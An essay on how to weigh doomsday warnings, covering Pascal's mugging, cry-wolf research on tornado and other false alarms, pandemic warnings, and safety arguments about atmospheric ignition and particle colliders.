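Dylan Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, rewrites the story as a doomsday warning. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague, and that the brewery can finish a vaccine only if somebody buys the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the brewery story one in a million, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. But 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, so the pint saves ten lives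 on average. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early for some other reason. Even if the chance of that is 99%, the pint still saves a tenth of a life on average.

Even if Pascal ignores future generations, the expected benefit is still greater than the £2 price of the pint. A one in a quadrillion chance of saving the 8 billion people alive today is equivalent to saving 0.000008 lives on average, which is worth £16 if a life is worth £2 million.

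Pascal might reply that refusing the pint could save the world just as easily as buying it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Balfour's mugger answers that they would have to be exactly equal to cancel. If they aren't, a tiny difference can outweigh every other consideration in a person's life, even in choosing where to buy groceries.

Philosophers have proposed several limits, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that each has a counterintuitive consequence. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one worth 100 years with a slightly lower chance, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance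 in 10^21 of working. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must do at least one of three things: endorse giving up a sure gain for a ticket that will almost certainly fail, let people refuse a swap that would multiply their prize enormously for a slight loss of probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

One could refuse the devil by setting a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of what we do would then depend on how close the universe already was to that limit. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might count for almost nothing because wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. They find a limit on badness especially hard to accept, since extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they add up. The limit would also have to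 be surprisingly low. To refuse the pint on the figures above, Pascal would have to count the death of everyone on Earth as no worse than the loss of a billion lives.

Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. But we can make almost any probability small by dividing up the possibilities. If a danger has a one in a million chance of striking on any given day, it has about a 3.6% chance of striking within a century. With a cutoff at 1 in 100,000, a government would ignore this danger for ever if it decided day by day, but not if it planned for the century. Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved version that ignores only the best and worst extremes of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. Extinction is close to the worst possible outcome, so this version would consider an extinction risk below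 the cutoff only to break ties, even if a cheap remedy existed.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which makes a claim less credible in proportion to the number of people whose fate would depend on one person if the claim were true. This stops the mugger from gaining by naming a bigger number. But according to an encyclopedia entry also called *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might count against such claims even when they are probable enough to deserve attention. A few people have been in a position to affect billions, including the chemists who discovered the threat to the ozone layer.

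In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes a weaker rule based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For someone who is already very uncertain about how well the world will go, the rule supports most ordinary bets with a good average return, but never requires them to chase a sufficiently tiny chance of an enormous payoff. However, it often doesn't rank the options. For example, it permits Pascal either to keep his wallet or to hand it over.

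The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that decision theory fails when the values are huge, and that people can put it aside when it gives bad results, just as they managed without it for most of history. Putting it aside is a sensible response to the man in the pub, but people need a rule for when to do so. Otherwise they will do it whenever they dislike the answer, including when the warning is a good one.

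Any limit also risks excluding too much. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that it is hard to find a limit that counts against efforts to protect the long-term future but not against wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo still thinks it naive to say that we should put preventing extinction first even if our chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

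The mugging is a serious problem for decision theory but seldom a good reason to dismiss a doomsday claim. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and the same is true of many other warnings. A 1% risk of extinction might be an overestimate, but it is too large to count as a mugging. The comparison fits when someone admits that the probability is minute and relies entirely on the size of the disaster. If no evidence could distinguish their one in a quadrillion from one in a quintillion, multiplying it by a huge number is no basis for deciding what to do.

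### Looking and acting

The formula so far assumes that people must either heed a warning or dismiss it. But they can often look into it first, which usually takes much less time and money than acting on it.

Take the 2,000 warnings of which one is true. Dismissing them all is better than heeding them all, which costs 1,999, but it still costs 1,000, or 0.5 per warning. A check that established for certain whether a warning was true would therefore be worth making if it cost less than 0.5. If it cost 0.01, it would be worth making even if only one warning in 100,000 were true, a probability about a hundred times lower than the threshold for acting. Real checks make mistakes, so they are worth less than this. Even so, Price's low threshold is much easier to defend for investigating a warning than for acting on it.

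A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Scott Alexander gives an example from a summer job as a lifeguard. Lifeguards look over the pool every 15 to 30 seconds. The commenter estimated that the chance of someone drowning at any given check was about 1 in 100,000. A lifeguard who always assumed nobody was drowning would be right 99.999% of the time, but at least one child would have died. It makes sense to keep looking because a glance takes almost no effort.

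Getting information can be burdensome, and in his reply, *Rock is Strong*, Mowshowitz complains that Alexander ignores this. One of Alexander's characters is a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. Mowshowitz calculates that she would see about 160,000 patients in her career, and supposes that she would miss three cancers, one of them incurable, which works out to one preventable death for every 80,000 patients. Examining everyone thoroughly might save those two people, but it would also mean many unpleasant tests and some needless treatment, so the lazy doctor may do less harm than a careful one.

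Information can even have negative value if people will overreact to it. A patient may be better off not knowing about a cancer if doctors and relatives would insist on a miserable treatment that does little good. Mowshowitz notes that after a single attempt to blow up an aircraft with a shoe, passengers had to take off their shoes at airports for a decade. If a government can't look into a danger without overreacting to it, the harm from the overreaction counts against looking.

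Mowshowitz defends Alexander's weatherman, who never predicts hurricanes, on similar grounds. He argues that the town should ignore other forecasters' warnings and let its ships sail if those warnings mean a 2% chance of a hurricane, but should have fired the weatherman if they mean a 20% chance. By the threshold formula, both verdicts are right only if a missed hurricane harms the town between 4 and 49 times as much as the cancelled voyages do. Mowshowitz adds that the calculation looks very different if the "hurricane" is an engineered plague that kills everyone.

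### Who pays for the mistake

*F* and *M* also depend on whose losses we count. Suppose a retired accountant hears that a comet will destroy the Earth in ten years. The accountant can't deflect it, and no private precaution would help. Dismissing the warning makes the accountant no worse off even if it is true, so *M* is zero. Heeding a false warning would still bring worry and wasted effort, so the threshold is 100%. Someone in this position may reasonably ignore nearly every prediction of extinction, although a warning of collapse is a little different because stored food and water might help.

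A government that can build spacecraft is in a different position. Imagine a country of 10 million people facing a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each of them £10,000. A programme that prevents it for £10 a head saves each citizen £100 on average. But suppose the protection increases in proportion to the money, and each citizen decides separately whether to pay. One person's £10 then reduces their own expected loss by about a thousandth of a penny. A citizen who cares only about their own money will keep the £10, and if everyone does the same, they are all worse off. A citizen who cared equally about everyone would pay, because each £10 prevents an expected £100 of losses across the country.

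It can therefore be reasonable for each person to dismiss a warning, even if the result is disastrous when everyone does. Influence also matters, because a reader who privately dismisses a warning changes almost nothing, while an editor or a minister can change what thousands of others do. Price makes this point about *Nature*, the leading scientific journal. NASA at least had committees whose job was to weigh the engineers' advice, even though they failed. No institution had that job for AI when Price was writing in 2023, so Price thought the responsibility fell on bodies with influence over the debate, including *Nature*.

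The people who decide may also be able to leave others with the loss. Mowshowitz suggests that, besides relying on the rule that house prices always go up, the bankers of 2008 could expect the government to rescue them if prices fell, which made the risk look much smaller to them than it was for the public. People who call for precautions can also shift losses onto others, as when a campaigner who doesn't need a new medicine asks for its approval to be delayed. In Alexander's port town, merchants who counted only their cancelled voyages would set the threshold for a hurricane warning too high, and sailors' families who counted only the drowned might set it too low.

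## How people respond after repeated false alarms

A false alarm can also do harm later by making people less likely to believe the next warning. This is called the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

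Some loss of trust is reasonable. If 74% of tornado warnings are false, a warning means a 26% chance of a tornado somewhere in the warned area. If 87% are false, the chance is 13%, so people who know their local record should be half as confident. But they should act differently only if 13% is too low a chance to make taking shelter worthwhile. Sheltering in a bathroom for half an hour is so little trouble that 13% may be plenty. People may therefore have learned from false alarms even if a study finds no change in their behaviour. To find out, researchers also have to ask them how often they think local warnings are false.

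### Tornado warnings

The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, which are frequent and are checked afterwards by the National Weather Service. The Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes that struck different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other influences, such as tornado strength and how early the warning came. But they had no data on whether anyone took shelter, so they inferred the cry-wolf effect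 from the casualties.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews with households, each within about a month of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. In counties with more false alarms, people were less likely to have acted on the warning. In the study's statistical models, a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any action, and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

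Yet these people had little idea how often the warnings were false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of the areas. Their ratings didn't predict whether they had acted. People who trusted their local forecasters tended to think false alarms were rarer, whatever the true ratio.

Respondents also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. A few said there is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. So the Weather Service may count a warning as a false alarm even if a resident remembers it as a sensible precaution.

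Trainor and colleagues rightly urge caution about their results. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and 31% of those who did were over 65, compared with 13% of people in the counties surveyed. Only two of the 17 events were plain false alarms, and people who have just seen a tornado flatten part of their county are likely to think well of the warnings.

It is also odd that a false-alarm ratio people don't know should affect what they do. They may have learned from experience roughly how often warnings are false. Or the counties may differ in other ways. Cho and Kurdzo (2019) note in *Weather Radar Network Benefit Model for Tornadoes* that the ratio varies with time of day, population density and how common tornadoes are. In a thinly populated county, for example, the warning for a tornado that nobody sees may be recorded as a false alarm. If people there also live further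 from a hospital, the county could have more false alarms and more deaths without any cry-wolf effect.

### Residents who don't know the record

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It used four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 39 on average. The actual share of warnings that were false averaged about 87% in their counties, and roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false. Respondents' ratings had almost no correlation with the actual shares (0.01).

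Comparing 39 with 87 is a little unfair, because a rating between "never" and "certainly" isn't quite an estimate of a percentage. The lack of correlation between people's ratings and their counties' records is harder to dismiss. If people had noticed the record at all, those in counties with worse records should have given higher ratings. Their counties had each received about a dozen warnings in five years, so they had some experience to judge from.

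The true false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people reported taking action after a warning, but people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Lim and colleagues call this puzzling. People who shelter every time may be more likely to notice when nothing happens than people who sleep through warnings. If so, acting on warnings makes people more aware of false alarms, and the survey can't show how that awareness affects them.

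Asked how a false alarm would affect them, about 58% of people said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings and 38% said they would second-guess them. Some must have agreed with both kinds of statement. Their main feelings after a false alarm were relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than they had been during the warning.

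*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* surveyed 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, about a heavy rain warning during tropical storm Yun-yeung in 2023. It compared people who had thought false alarms were common with otherwise similar people who hadn't, and found no significant difference in any protective action. But a sample of this size can easily miss a modest effect. Even with two groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten percentage points if half of each group took precautions.

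### Salting imaginary roads

In an experiment, researchers can control the record of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, given a forecast and a computer's recommendation. Salting cost $1,000 in game money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%.

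The final analysis included 354 students, who played through 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. The computer recommended salt to some groups at the slightest risk of frost, and to others only when frost was fairly likely. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more closely than those of a group that never saw it.

| Chance of frost at which the computer recommended salt | Recommendations that were false alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
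|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The students followed the advice least when the computer gave the most or the fewest false alarms. Yet they trusted the computer with the fewest false alarms most, even though it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A student who always followed its advice would have lost $70,000, compared with $55,000 for following the computer that used a 20% threshold. The most trusted computer therefore did not give the best advice, and a forecaster who wants to be trusted has a reason to warn too seldom.

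Cutting false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to the students' decisions or compliance. Telling them the probability of frost improved both. Someone told to salt the roads may feel misled if the morning is mild, but a mild morning is consistent with a 25% chance of frost. This is a practical argument against apocalyptic forecasts that give a date but no probability.

The experiment tested only false alarm rates from 53% to 68%, so it doesn't show how people treat an adviser who is wrong 99% of the time. That rate is closer to what people who use the dismissal rule believe about prophets of doom.

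People also respond to missed dangers. In another experiment, described in Nautilus, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues gave participants forecasts for ten seasons and let them pay for protection against extreme weather. Participants spent less on protection when the forecasts often gave false alarms. When the forecasts often missed extreme seasons, participants spent more, whether or not there was a warning, because they had stopped trusting forecasts of safe seasons.

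### Why casualty counts and surveys disagree

The studies differ in what they mean by a record of false alarms and in how they measure people's response to it.

| Study | False alarms | Response | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual | Reported action | Less action |
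| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived | Reported action | No significant difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual | Reported action | No significant difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived | Reported action | Slightly more action |
| *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio* | Perceived | Reported action | No significant difference |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Actual | Decisions in a game | Worse decisions at the highest rate |

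Three of the four results for actual false alarms show a cry-wolf effect, but none of the three for perceived false alarms do. The two kinds of result don't really contradict each other, because people's perceptions of false alarms barely correspond to the actual ones.

Casualty figures can also reveal a change too small for a survey to detect. Suppose 90% of people take shelter where warnings are fairly reliable and 88% where they aren't, and that tornadoes kill only people who don't shelter. The share who don't shelter rises from 10% to 12%, so deaths rise by 20%, which is within Simmons and Sutter's range. A survey of 400 people in each place would usually miss the two-point difference, because the margin of error on that difference would be about four points.

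Trainor and Lim reached conflicting results on the actual false-alarm ratio. Trainor's team asked about a warning in the past month, while Lim's respondents had to remember further back. The county ratios in the Southeast were also bunched near the top, which makes their effect harder to detect. On the whole, the evidence suggests a modest cry-wolf effect for tornadoes, but it doesn't show that people discount warnings in proportion to a false-alarm record they know.

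### Sirens that almost never sound

Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people, lies below a 200-foot dam. If the dam failed, it could send a 30-foot wave through the town. In July 2020 a siren and a recorded voice told residents that the dam had failed. Many fled or tried to, until they learned that a work crew had set off the system by accident. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor told Nautilus that when the siren sounds he drives to the evacuation site and nobody joins him there. But the director of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left the centre better prepared.

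It makes sense for residents of Carnation to discount the siren heavily. Suppose the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year. If the siren goes off by mistake once in 30 years, there is roughly a 1 in 330 chance that the dam has failed when it sounds. If it goes off by mistake twice a year, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. A resident might then sensibly phone a neighbour before leaving, but ignoring the siren altogether would still be unwise, because residents have at most an hour to escape.

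In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. A correction followed 38 minutes later. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time. Because the same false alarm seems to have moved people in opposite directions, an average could hide both reactions.

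### From swine flu to COVID-19

Influenza seems to be a case of crying wolf on a much larger scale, beginning with the American vaccination campaign of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine was also linked to about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare paralysing illness, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a pandemic of a different swine flu. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, far fewer than many had feared, and politicians at the Council of Europe accused the organisation of exaggerating. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. So the 2009 warning was right about the pandemic, though some forecasts greatly overstated its severity.

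The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020. For several weeks, many journalists and officials in Europe and America told the public that ordinary flu was the bigger threat. Flu had killed more people in their own countries by then, but early deaths are a poor guide to an outbreak that doubles every few days. The organisation estimates that the pandemic had caused roughly 15 million excess deaths worldwide by the end of 2021.

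The order of events doesn't show that the earlier episodes caused the later dismissal. About half of the Americans alive in 2009 were under five or not yet born in 1976. People who played down the virus in early 2020 usually compared it with seasonal flu, and they had other reasons to play it down, including low case counts, fear of causing panic and the cost of closing businesses.

Some people do connect the episodes. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and former member of parliament, led the Council of Europe's criticism of the 2009 warnings and in March 2020 argued that the alarm about the coronavirus was also unfounded. But someone naturally distrustful of health authorities would probably have dismissed both warnings, however the first turned out. To tell whether the first alarm made people dismiss the second, researchers would need to know what the same people thought of health authorities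 before the first.

There is better evidence that false alarms affect budgets. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine in 2009 and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten, and critics ridiculed the health minister for the waste. The state held about a billion surgical masks at the time, but less than a fifth of that number by early 2020. The ridicule doesn't fully explain the decline, because many masks had expired and the government had changed the rules on who should buy new ones. Still, ministers understandably wanted to avoid being accused of overspending again.

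The cry-wolf explanation does not easily account for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, which also went through the mild pandemic of 2009 yet reacted quickly in 2020. All three had suffered from SARS, a deadlier coronavirus, in 2003. This suggests that a real disaster can leave a stronger impression than a later false alarm, though three small, wealthy places are a limited sample.

Even someone who had followed every episode should have learned little from them. The warnings of 1976, 2003 and 2009 all ended mildly for most Western countries. Even if one such warning in ten led to catastrophe, the chance of three mild outcomes in a row would be 73%.

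### Warnings about the end of the world

JungKyu Rhys Lim told Nautilus that people's responses to tornado warnings, in a region used to them, may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a warning of an unprecedented dam failure. Doomsday claims differ even more from tornado warnings. People learn within the hour whether a tornado warning was true, but they must wait decades to check a prediction about 2050. Tornado warnings also come from one agency, the Weather Service, so a resident who stops trusting them is judging a single source by its record. Doomsday claims come from preachers, physicists and campaigners who have little to do with one another, so dismissing them as a class means holding one group's failures against another.

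Participants in Hembach-Stunden's experiment stopped trusting reassuring forecasts after those forecasts proved wrong. People can't learn this way about extinction, because nobody survives one that forecasters missed. Experience can therefore teach people to distrust predictions of extinction, but not assurances that it won't happen.

People in the Southeast had received about a dozen local warnings in five years and still couldn't say how often such warnings were false. People probably know the record of doomsday claims no better, since they have never heard of most of them. Someone who says that these predictions *always* fail is more likely to be repeating a general impression than reporting a count.

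Many people do not dismiss doomsday claims. In a survey of 1,409 American adults, nearly one in three expected the world to end within their lifetime (Billet, White and colleagues, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*). The researchers deliberately recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*), so the figure may not hold for the whole country, but it is far too high for dismissal to be universal. Five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China also found that people consider preventing human extinction a priority for society (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024, *Beliefs about the end of humanity*).

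Billet and colleagues measured how soon people thought the end of the world would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control they felt they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each person to read about one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. People who thought the end was near considered the risk more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. This counts against the idea that believers in doom give up. People who expected a divine power to end the world were less willing to support such measures.

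These patterns held after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, but a survey like this can't prove that the beliefs caused the attitudes. It also didn't test whether failed predictions had changed anyone's mind. Still, the results suggest that people apply the dismissal rule selectively. A person can, for example, be certain that God will soon end the world and still see little need for drastic action to prevent a nuclear war.

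## Deciding whether a warning about a new technology belongs with the earlier ones

A person could know the whole record of false alarms and still not know whether a new warning belongs in it. The degree-4 curves that best predicted London's temperatures in 2000 would be badly wrong in Sydney, where January is midsummer, but no one could tell this from the London readings alone. Similarly, much of the record behind the dismissal rule comes from a time when no human invention could have destroyed civilisation. Anyone who said then that a machine would end the world was wrong, however good their reasoning, so their failures are weak evidence about a machine that might have the power to do it.

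*Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that defends people who warn about AI, gives the example of American horses and mules. Their number grew throughout the nineteenth century, reached about 26 million by 1915, and fell to about 3 million by 1960. A breeder in 1910 who expected the growth to continue could have cited all the past figures as support, but the facts that mattered were about engines, which horse counts didn't cover.

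A difference between a new warning and earlier ones is good evidence that the new one is true only if false warnings usually lack it. Nearly everyone who warns about a new technology says that this time is different. Suppose 1% of such warnings are true, and that people say this about 99% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones. Hearing it should then raise the probability that a warning is true from 1% to 1.04%. Now suppose outsiders can check for a feature that half of the true warnings have but only 5% of the false ones do. Finding it should raise the probability from 1% to about 9%.

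### Differences that outsiders can check

One reason to treat a warning differently from earlier ones is that specialists accept its physical mechanism, including specialists who doubt the warning. Rowland and Molina's account of how CFCs destroy ozone had separate steps that other chemists could test in a laboratory. Nobody had a comparable account of how the jolting of a train would drive passengers mad. A mechanism with many uncertain steps is much less likely to be right than it looks. If five independent steps each have an even chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 3%.

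Another consideration is a technology's destructive reach. If a technology can already kill millions, the failure of warnings about coffee and railways is little evidence about it, though reach alone doesn't show that a disaster is likely. *Memetic Judo #1* credits the AI researcher Connor Leahy with the idea of a technology's "blast radius". A sword does more damage than a club, an explosion in a TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can level many cities. The post concludes that the radius will eventually cover the whole Earth, but trends in destructive power can stop, as the trend in horses did. The largest bomb anyone has exploded is still the 50-megaton Soviet device of 1961.

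A third consideration is whether there are early signs that somebody can measure, such as the hole in the ozone layer. Their absence is reassuring only if the danger would have produced them by now. The ozone hole was not reported until 11 years after the warning.

Finally, specialists may disagree about a new danger, whereas they were united in rejecting earlier scares. Some people expected the world to end in December 2012, when a cycle of the Maya calendar finished, but astronomers saw no reason to agree. If half the astronomers had been worried, it would have been a very different warning. A single dissenter means much less, because almost any claim has at least one specialist who supports it.

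*Memetic Judo #1* goes further and argues that doomsday claims with wide expert support have a good record. Of its four examples, it counts overpopulation as false, and ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people averted or reduced. But its author compiled the list from memory and left out the millennium bug, which many engineers took seriously. Also, the ozone warning wasn't about extinction. The list is a reason to look at warnings that experts support, but it can't justify the post's conclusion that we should assume by default they are true.

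### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory that built the bomb, took a train to Michigan to discuss this with a senior colleague, Arthur Compton. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the physics behind the fear:

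1. The explosion heats the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy.
2. That energy heats the surrounding air, where more nitrogen fuses, and the reaction spreads.
3. Meanwhile the hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
4. The reaction can keep spreading only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

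Hans Bethe, who led the theory group at Los Alamos, didn't believe in the danger "from the first minute" and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller later worked through the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse very easily, which exaggerated the danger, and still found that the air would always lose energy faster than it gained it. They wrote this up in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

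The margin was limited because the ratio of energy losses to gains, which Konopinski, Teller and Marvin called the "safety factor", shrank as the temperature rose. They also had no measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this, without telling some of the experimenters the purpose. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

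In a well-known version of the story, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis in the 1946 report for deriving such a figure. Kent asked Bethe through an intermediary, and Bethe thought that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

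Someone who applied the dismissal rule in 1942 would have been right, but they would still have dismissed the warning if nitrogen fused more readily and air trapped X-rays. The calculation would have given a different answer in that case. It also matters that the person who raised the alarm helped to refute it.

Weapons physicists could get such calculations wrong. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout fatally irradiated a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the theory but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Their prediction was a best guess, so an omission could easily make it too low. The ignition calculation had more protection against such errors because the physicists who made it deliberately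 used the most pessimistic assumptions they could about nitrogen fusion.

### Colliders and cosmic rays

Particle colliders raised a similar fear in a form that was harder to settle. Shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, the laboratory asked four physicists to examine ways in which it might destroy the Earth. Their paper, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concentrates on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. For that to happen, four conditions would all have to hold:

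- Large amounts of strange matter would have to be stable.
- Very small lumps would have to last long enough to do harm.
- The collider would have to be able to make them.
- The lumps would need a negative charge, since positive ones would repel ordinary nuclei.

Jaffe and colleagues thought every condition unlikely, and knew of no plausible case for the last two. They also had evidence that didn't depend on the theory of strange matter alone. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. By the team's estimate, about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on its surface without destroying the Moon.

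Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) made the same kind of argument for the Large Hadron Collider in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. They calculated that at least 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with enough energy to match the collider's collisions have struck the Earth. About 10^17 collisions were expected at each of the collider's two main detectors, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of the whole experiment about 100,000 times.

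Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the comparison. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision makes keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be slow enough to stay. To close this gap for black holes, the physicists Giddings and Mangano looked at white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop a fast black hole. They identified eight that were old enough and had weak enough magnetic fields to serve as evidence. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, those stars should have disappeared long ago.

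*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law review article about lawsuits to stop the collider, points out that this was the third argument in nine years.

| Year | Why black holes were no danger | What weakened the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future could make one | In 2001 theorists showed that, if space has extra dimensions, the new collider might make one every second |
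| 2003 | Any black hole would evaporate at once | Nobody has observed this evaporation, and in 2004 one of the physicists who had supported the theory called it an open question |
| 2008 | Eight white dwarfs have survived | The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that some black holes might slip through them |

Johnson also shows how the conclusion grew stronger as it passed through the institution, although no new calculations supported the later wording. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a committee above them said that the work excluded "any possibility" of harm.

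This is a fair complaint about how the physicists presented their case, but it does less damage to the case itself. Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate, although Johnson suggests that the physicists had almost abandoned that argument by 2008. They used the stars to show what would follow if black holes didn't evaporate. A critic therefore had to suppose that extra dimensions exist, that black holes form but don't evaporate, and that they can destroy the Earth but not a white dwarf. Someone can also doubt one premise of a safety argument without believing in the danger. William Unruh, who had called evaporation an open question, told the New York Times that the collider's critics had missed the point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

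The dispute also lacked the other features of a serious warning. According to Johnson, all the particle physicists seemed to agree there was no danger, and the leading critics came from other fields. Each collision releases about as much energy as two mosquitoes flying into each other, so nobody could point to demonstrated destructive power. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) notes that experiments at the collider have looked for microscopic black holes and found none.

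The years without a disaster are only weak evidence that the collider is safe. Otto Rössler, one of the critics, calculated that the world might end a little over five years after the first collisions at full energy. The collider has run close to its full energy since 2015, so that prediction has failed. But in one of the cases Giddings and Mangano considered, a stable black hole might need at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth. A decade of safety can't rule that out, so they relied on evidence from stars.

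### A comfortable margin

Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper limit on the risk from RHIC's ten years of operation. The limit was about 1 in 10,000 under one set of assumptions about strangelets and about 1 in 50,000 under another. The first version of their paper described these limits as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent objected that nobody would be comforted by such odds if they thought about what was at stake. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth equals an average of 600,000 deaths. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had used the rate of exploding stars to get a much lower limit of 1 in 50 million. That still equals an average of 120 deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Dar and his colleagues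 had also said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but over that period their limit would allow about a 63% chance that it destroyed the Earth.

These figures are upper limits, and Kent says the real risk may well be zero, but argues that someone who offers a limit as sufficient reassurance should be willing to accept a risk that large. For comparison, British rules on nuclear waste allowed at most about a one in a million chance per year of an accident that would typically kill a handful of people. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 per year.

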